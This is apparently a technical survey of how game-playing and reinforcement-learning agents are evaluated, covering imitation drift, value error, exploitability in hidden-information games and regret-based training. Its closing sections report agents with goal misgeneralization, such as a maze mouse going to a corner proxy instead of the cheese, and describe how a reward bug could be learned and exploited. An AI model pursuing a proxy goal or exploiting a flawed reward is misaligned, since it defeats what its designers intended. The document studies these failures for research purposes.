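3. Ask the expert for the correct action in those states.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, train again, and repeat.

DAgger often takes a lot of work because a person has to supply the answers. In the attacker-defender game it would take almost none, since the formula can label any position.

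Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that shows why removing drift may not be enough. If a network errs at rate ε in the states it visits, and no single error adds more than u to its loss, its total loss over T steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$, the expected number of mistakes times the largest loss from one. An agent without drift can therefore still do badly if its few mistakes cause large losses.

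### What the comparison tests

The counts of fatal mistakes show which errors lost the games, but not why the supervised network made them, because both explanations predict more fatal mistakes.

Some of the evidence favors the first explanation. The reinforcement learner's saved positions came from its whole training, including its poor early games, so the supervised network had trained on more than expert play. Severe drift into unfamiliar positions should also have lowered the supervised network's share of correct moves, but that share stayed high. Milder drift remains possible, since one bad choice in an unfamiliar position is enough to lose.

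The gap could widen at higher K without any drift, because raising K may make the correct rule harder to learn, as discussed earlier. Longer games do give errors more time to compound, but Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that an imitator's loss need not grow with the length of the task. Their result applies if the total reward is bounded, the same network acts at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the imitator's loss. The attacker-defender study doesn't match their setting exactly, since its training positions didn't come from an expert's games.

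Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first would apply DAgger, so that the supervised defender trains on positions from its own games. If that closed the gap, drift would be the likelier cause. The second would keep the original positions but give more weight to those where one choice wins and the other loses. If that closed the gap, the likelier cause would be the equal weighting of mistakes. Raghu and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

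*Faynt* (2026) reports something close to the second experiment, using the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. It compares a network with 75 million parameters to one with 10 million that had received further supervised training. The smaller network was slightly worse at predicting actions in a fixed set of validation data, with a loss of 0.769 against 0.765, but it won 106 of 152 test games, while the larger network won 69. On a weighted version of the loss, the smaller network had the lower loss, 0.757 against 0.775, and ranking all four tested networks by weighted loss gave the same order as ranking them by win rate. However, four networks is a small sample, and the researchers had used the weighted loss to choose which versions of the supervised networks to keep.

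*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts a well-known parallel in Go. The team behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained a network to predict expert moves, and it was right 57% of the time. Without search, it won 11% of games against Pachi, a strong Go program. After further training by self-play, it won 85%. But the moves counted as correct were ones that people had played, which may not have been the best. The attacker-defender result is more striking because the supervised defender learned from perfect answers and still lost more games.

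### Better values without better results

An agent can also have lower value error than another and still get worse results. Boige and colleagues found this in September 2026 when they compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, a simpler method.

Both methods learn from self-play and train a network to estimate how good a position is, but they give the network different targets. AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the final result. Approximate value iteration looks one move ahead and uses the best value it finds:

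$$y(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) - \gamma V(s') \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the position after move $a$, and $V$ is the network's current estimate for the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is needed because that player is the opponent at $s'$. Training moves the network's estimate for $s$ toward $y(s)$. The method uses no tree search and plays a random move 30% of the time to explore.

In AlphaZero's training, one late mistake can mislabel the positions before it. Approximate value iteration avoids this, but it learns from the network's own estimates, which may be wrong. Methods that do this can become unstable, particularly when they use a neural network and explore with moves they wouldn't normally choose. Boige and colleagues saw no such instability in 20 training runs on each game.

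They gave both methods the same amount of training data and tested AlphaZero with 32 to 512 simulations per move. Value iteration had the lower value error in Connect Four and in 7×7 Hex, even against AlphaZero's largest search. The two agents then played each other from fixed openings, taking both sides of each. A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| Game | Average score of value iteration against AlphaZero (512 simulations) | 95% interval |
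|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
| Hex | +0.38 | +0.29 to +0.47 |

Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.38 means value iteration won 69% of the games. In Connect Four, the agent with the more accurate values lost narrowly.

Part of the gap in value error arises because AlphaZero's network learns to predict the average result of self-play, which can differ from the result under perfect play. If self-play games from a won position end in a win 60% of the time and a loss 40%, the average result is 0.2. A network that predicts 0.2 has learned its target exactly, but its value error is 0.8 because the position is worth 1 under perfect play.

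### How search makes up for poor values

The two players in the match also chose their moves differently. Value iteration looked one move ahead, which takes at most seven network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512.

Suppose an agent must choose between two moves. Its network rates the position after the first at 0.3 from the agent's side and the position after the second at 0.5, but the second move lets the opponent complete a line of four on the next turn. An agent that looks one move ahead uses these estimates and chooses the second move. An agent that searches further finds the opponent's reply, replaces the 0.5 with the exact result of −1, and chooses the first. The network's estimate is just as wrong, but it no longer affects the decision.

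Search can correct errors like this more easily when there are few moves to check. From the openings used in the matches, Connect Four has at most 343 three-move sequences, fewer than AlphaZero's 512 simulations, while Hex has 2,162 two-move sequences. AlphaZero doesn't check every sequence, but this difference may explain why its search helped more in Connect Four. The results on F-Games, the randomly generated game trees, fit this explanation. Value iteration had the lower value error on all three tree shapes, but its advantage in regret was smaller on the deep, narrow trees.

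When the agent compares positions after a single move, an error that adds the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which move looks best. But a deeper search may compare positions where different players are to move. An error that always favors the player to move then raises some estimates and lowers others, so it can change which move the agent chooses.

### Swapping the values inside the same search

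To find out whether the better values were useful, Boige and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search with the other network evaluating positions, a test they call cross-inference. They kept AlphaZero's move probabilities and the number of simulations the same, so any difference in play had to come from the values.

The swap lowered AlphaZero's error rate, measured against the perfect solvers, at every search size tested in both games. AlphaZero therefore won narrowly in Connect Four despite having worse values than its opponent, because its search and move probabilities more than made up for them.

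A second test in Connect Four removed the move probabilities and had both value networks guide a plain search to a fixed depth. Both agents improved as the search got deeper, but the one using value iteration's network stayed well ahead.

The same thing happened in larger games. In Othello and 9×9 Go, value iteration's one-move lookahead lost to MiniZero, a separate AlphaZero-style program using 200 simulations per move. When the researchers put value iteration's network into MiniZero's search, MiniZero got stronger. Without an oracle, the matches can't show how close the play was to optimal.

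Cross-inference is a diagnostic test. It is an inefficient way to build an agent because the search has to run two networks. It also doesn't show that value iteration's estimates would be better against every opponent. AlphaZero's estimates contain some information about how often players make mistakes, which might be useful against opponents who make similar ones.

### Choosing a measure

These measures disagree because they answer different questions:

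| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Has the agent learned a particular rule? | Share of moves that agree with the rule |
| How often does it choose an optimal move? | Oracle-match rate, accepting every optimal move |
| How much do its choices cost if play is perfect afterwards? | Average regret |
| Can it keep a win through a whole game? | Error rate against a perfect opponent |
| Are its position estimates accurate? | Value error |
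| Do those estimates lead to better decisions? | Results after swapping them into the same search |
| Which of two complete agents is stronger against the other? | Head-to-head score |

Accuracy on single positions doesn't show how well an agent plays whole games. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests language models on won positions in Chinese chess. The models chose the correct first move 26.1% of the time, but an agent also has to respond to the defender's replies. Even when an agent played the first move of its simulated line, the defender's actual reply differed from the simulated one about half the time.

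Weighting mistakes by severity also helps only if severity is measured against the agent's goal. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how many points each move gives up compared with the choice of KataGo, a strong Go program. By that measure, AI players appear to make more than four times as many errors as human professionals. But a Go player needs only to finish ahead, and the programs maximize their chance of winning. Once they have a decisive lead, they often give up a few points to make the position safer. The researchers therefore stop counting errors when either player's estimated chance of winning passes 90%.

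An unweighted count of mistakes is still useful for checking whether an agent has learned a rule, but it shouldn't be the only measure of how well the agent plays. Measuring how much each mistake affects the result usually takes little extra work. In the attacker-defender game, a grader has to compute the potential of both parts to find the formula's move, and can use the same two numbers to tell whether the wrong choice would lose the game.

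## When the exact optimum is missing

The measures described so far rely on an oracle that gives the best moves in any position. In games with hidden information, a move may be neither right nor wrong by itself. In many single-agent tasks, a best possible return exists but nobody can calculate it. Researchers have developed substitutes for both cases, and each can give misleading results.

### When the best policy is a random mix

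Rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both players choose at once. In *OpenSpiel*, a guide to a widely used library of games and algorithms, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) explain why simultaneous choice counts as hidden information. The game would be the same if the first player wrote down a move and placed it face down before the second player chose.

Rock, paper and scissors all have an average payoff of 0 against an opponent who plays each a third of the time. An agent that always plays rock would have a match rate of 100% and no regret against that opponent. But it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. Its mistake is playing rock too often, which no grader could detect from a single move.

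A grader therefore has to judge the whole policy. A **best response** to a policy is an opposing policy that gets the highest average result against it, such as always playing paper against an agent that always plays rock. A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

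**NashConv** measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If $u_i$ is player i's average result, then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. **Exploitability** is NashConv divided by the number of players. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the two $u_i(\pi)$ terms cancel, so exploitability is the average result of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players use the same policy:

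| Policy | Best response | Exploitability | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | 1 | 2 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Always paper | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Each move a third of the time | Any policy | 0 | 0 |

If an agent with zero exploitability plays both sides equally often, no opponent can beat it on average. But it may not win much against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses each move with equal probability only breaks even against an agent that always plays rock, even though a beginner could beat that opponent every round.

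In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) also found that an agent's losses in a match were a poor guide to how badly it could lose. They trained an agent with A2C on Leduc poker, a small six-card game, and matched it against a player very close to equilibrium. That player won 0.72 per game, only 30% of what a best response could have won. The trained agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that chose its actions at random.

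Testing against a fixed set of opponents can also overrate an agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws. Results can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Exploitability is less useful for games like chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong agent that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns. Grading individual moves easily distinguishes the two.

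### Exact exploitability in five large games

Calculating exploitability requires a best response, which is harder to find than the best move in a fully visible position. The responding player knows only its **information state**, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. It must choose the same action, or the same random mix of actions, in all the positions it can't tell apart.

Most earlier studies calculated exact exploitability only for small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that can do it for five games with millions:

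| Game | Positions | Information states | Average result for first player at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

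In Liar's Dice, players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges the last claim. The other games are tic-tac-toe and Hex with the opponent's moves hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another in the standard versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

The value of 1 for 3×3 Dark Hex means the first player can always win. Rudolph and colleagues found a strategy that does so without randomness, so optimal play with hidden information doesn't always require it. They suspect no such strategy exists on a 4×4 board.

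The program calculates exploitability in three steps:

1. It gives each sequence of a player's own observations and actions a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the player's policy assigns to those actions.
2. It holds one player's weights fixed and calculates the payoff that each of the other player's sequences would bring.
3. It works backward from the end of the game and picks the action with the highest payoff in each information state. This gives the best response and its value.

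This representation is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. The program also calculates payoffs as needed instead of storing them all. On a 24-core server, it found a best response in 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 for the tic-tac-toe games and 47 for the Hex games. OpenSpiel's general routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB.

The researchers used the program to test a common belief about self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that keeps learning to beat its current policy may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Many researchers therefore thought that ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO were unsuitable for hidden information, and developed specialized methods:

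- **Fictitious play** trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies.
- **Double oracle** trains a best response to an equilibrium mix of earlier policies.
- **Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR)** reduces a measure of missed payoff in each information state separately.

Rudolph and colleagues tested one deep-learning version of each (NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER), along with R-NaD, which stabilizes self-play by penalizing departures from a reference policy. They compared these four with three generic policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD.

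Each of the seven methods was tested on each game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds per combination, which took 5,250 runs. The best five combinations were then rerun with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

None of the specialized methods outperformed the three generic ones, which did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods or matched them in some cases, but ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game and PSRO in most. On each of the four board games, at least half of PSRO's 50 combinations ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means that a best response always wins. Matches between the trained agents showed a similar pattern.

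Poor settings may explain why PPO looked weak in earlier studies. PPO can include an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. The best results came from bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A larger bonus makes sense in games where the best policy is random.

The experiment doesn't settle which methods are best in general. Four of the five games are similar, there are dozens of variants of the specialized methods, and preliminary tests suggested that every method would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The researchers had also predicted the result, so they were tuning methods they expected to lose, although they published every run. They say they haven't proved their hypothesis.

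The generic methods probably still had room for improvement. When checking their code, the researchers approximated MMD's exploitability in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe at about 0.14, far above the exact value of 0.0004 for a version of CFR that stores the whole policy in a table. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer method, VRPO, had over 15% lower exploitability than all its baselines in games of moderate size, while using about 5% more computation.

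### Learning a best response

Exact calculation is infeasible for much larger games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points. For these games, Timbers and colleagues proposed training a second agent, the exploiter, to beat the one being tested.

Once the tested agent's policy is frozen, it becomes part of the exploiter's environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Timbers and colleagues approached this problem with an AlphaZero-style combination of a neural network and tree search.

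The exploiter can't do better than an exact best response, so its result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins heavily, it has proved that the agent has a weakness. If it fails, either the agent is hard to exploit or the exploiter didn't learn well enough. In cases where the exact answer was available, the learned exploiters found most of the NashConv, but not always the same share:

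| Game | Agent tested | NashConv found | Exact NashConv | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Trained with A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Trained with A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Simplified Texas hold'em | Random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |
| Simplified Texas hold'em | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |

This variation can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent has a true NashConv of 2.0 and the exploiter finds 95% of it, while another has a true NashConv of 2.5 and the exploiter finds 69%. The measured values are 1.9 and about 1.7, so the second agent wrongly appears less exploitable.

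Local best response, an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written poker rule, had the opposite strengths. It found only 65% of the NashConv for the random agent but 99% for the agent that always calls, because its rule is based on the assumption that opponents always call.

The exploiter's failures in chess are harder to interpret. It learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent trained for 50,000 updates, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. A better-trained exploiter might still have beaten them.

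Learned exploiters are also slow. In Leduc poker, the learned method took 150 seconds to find a best response and the exact method took 30 microseconds, so there is no reason to use the learned method when the exact one is feasible.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) use both approaches in *NashDreamer*. Their agents learn a model of the game and train partly on games simulated with it. They calculated exact NashConv for three games, using Rudolph and colleagues' program for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Two other games were too large for exact calculation: 5×5 Battleship and a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards in secret to win points.

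For those two, they froze each trained agent and trained ten PPO exploiters against each side for 3,000 updates. They tested every exploiter over 100,000 games, took the best result for each side and added the two together. The table shows the average over ten trained agents, plus or minus two standard deviations:

| Game | Training method | Without the learned model | With the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
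| Goofspiel | R-NaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 0.168 ± 0.139 |
| Goofspiel | MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 0.763 ± 0.075 |
| Battleship | R-NaD | 1.155 ± 0.183 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |
| Battleship | MMD | 1.022 ± 0.150 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |

The learned model clearly helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but not the other two combinations. The ranges describe how much individual agents varied, so overlapping ranges don't mean that the averages are indistinguishable.

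All these figures are lower bounds, and Holeček and Lisý warn against comparing them with exact values or with results from a different training budget. They also check for exploiters that clearly needed more training. A best response must do at least as well against the frozen agent as the agent's own policy does, so an exploiter that does worse fails the check. Every figure in the table passed, but one failed when they averaged the ten exploiters instead of taking the best. Passing doesn't prove that a bound is close to the true value, because the exploiters could have missed a weakness that takes longer to find.

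In head-to-head Goofspiel matches, the researchers saw no difference in win rate between agents trained with and without the model, despite the large difference in measured NashConv for R-NaD. They consider NashConv more reliable because a match tests an agent against only one opponent. But matches are still common for larger games. *BluffJAX* (2026), for example, reports exploitability for two small poker games and uses fixed, pre-trained opponents for the rest.

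### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In single-agent tasks, the missing quantity is usually the highest possible return. One reason to estimate it is to catch **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if it had a goal other than the one its reward specifies. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are an example.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted for each step. In most training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works as well as "go to the cheese". The researchers call the corner a **proxy goal**. A level is **distinguishing** if a policy can be perfect for the proxy goal but fall short on the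 true one, as when the cheese is somewhere else.

Their first theorem, on average reward, assumes that returns range from 0 to 1 and that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal.

The proof bounds that policy's average loss in training. The policy loses nothing on ordinary levels, because the two goals require the same behavior there, and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and ε = 0.02, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is close enough to optimal. If 90% of levels after training are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each, its average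 loss there is more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that training could produce this mouse.

The second theorem replaces average reward with worst-case regret, measured over whole levels. **Minimax regret** means choosing the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[ V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta) \right]$$

The regret of a policy π on a level $\theta$ is $V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta)$, where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible return on that level and $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the policy's return. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and on any mixture of levels. With ε = 0.02, this rules out the mouse that loses more than 0.5 when the cheese moves, and the designer doesn't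 need to know what the proxy goal is.

The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since the objective already requires near-perfect play on every level. Training an agent to meet that objective is the hard part. The theorem also assumes that training can include any level the agent may face later and that the reward is reliable on all of them.

If the agent can't see everything that matters, some regret may be unavoidable, as it was in the column of cells with swapped controls. This weakens the guarantee. If every policy has a regret of at least 0.3 on some mix of levels, a policy can also have up to 0.3 of avoidable regret on easier levels without increasing its worst-case regret.

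Maximizing the worst-case return fails when some levels offer little reward to any policy. If walls block off the cheese, every policy gets 0, so that level is always among the worst and the agent can't learn anything from it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this method, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the stored training levels in most conditions, compared with around 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. Regret on unsolvable levels is 0, so selecting levels for high regret leaves them out.

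### Estimating regret in the mazes

The researchers then tested whether regret helps in practice. They compared ordinary training on random levels with two methods that store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. One of these methods, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones.

Both methods need the best possible return on each level, which the researchers supplied in two ways. The exact version calculated it, using the shortest path to the cheese in the simpler mazes. The estimated version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level:

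$$\text{Estimated regret} = \text{highest return so far} - \text{current average return}$$

In the first of three tasks, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

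With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and chest tasks until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents were still competent. They did well on ordinary levels, and they reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere. Without checking where the agents went, low scores could have meant that they couldn't navigate.

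The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did well in every task at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When training had no distinguishing levels, the main version of ACCEL couldn't create them, so it had no way to correct the agent. A variant that could move the cheese worked even without distinguishing levels to start from.

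In the dish task, longer training eventually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

The estimated version failed badly in the chest task, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to open many by chance. If it never does, the highest return so far stays low, and the estimate misses most of the regret.

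Suppose a mouse could open three chests on each of two levels, ignoring discounting. On the distinguishing level it averages 1 and has never opened more than one. On the ordinary level it averages 2.5 and has sometimes opened all three:

| Level | Best possible return | Highest so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
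| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A program that selects levels with high estimated regret would choose the ordinary level, even though the mouse has much more to learn from the other one. The estimate compares the agent with its own best attempt, so an agent that always makes the same mistake appears to have no regret. When rewards depend partly on luck, the estimate can also be too high, because one lucky episode may earn more than the best policy earns on average.

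The experimental setup also made misgeneralization more likely. In the dish task, the agent's input showed the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one. With a single layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the problem. The shares of 1% and 10% are therefore specific to these mazes and shouldn't be used as general safety thresholds.

### Optimal for the reward as written

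Every measure of optimality, whether it comes from an exact solver, a best response or an estimate of the highest return, depends on the reward or scoring rule that someone wrote down.

In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat their AlphaZero-style agent no matter how much search the agent used. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed while predicting a win with high probability. Human players would have removed the dead stones (those that can't avoid capture) and counted the game as a win for the agent. The program's scoring rule left those stones on the board, so the exploiter won. The agent was exploitable under that rule, but the result is weak evidence that it would lose to the same strategy under the rules people normally use.

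Suppose the designer of the cheese maze wants the mouse to find cheese but writes a reward for reaching the corner. An oracle calculates the shortest path to the corner, and a mouse that follows it has a match rate of 100% and no regret on any level, wherever the cheese is. The same behavior counted as goal misgeneralization when the reward was for the cheese. Regret can detect when an agent fails to pursue the stated reward, but not when that reward differs from what the designer wanted.

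Training on high-regret levels could even make a mistake in the reward more harmful. Suppose a bug gives the mouse 100 points for touching a certain wall in one level out of 100,000. A mouse trained on random levels might never discover it. But an exact oracle would compute an optimal return of at least 100 for that level, so the mouse's regret there would be very large. The training program would keep choosing that level until the mouse learned to touch the wall, and its regret there would then fall to zero.
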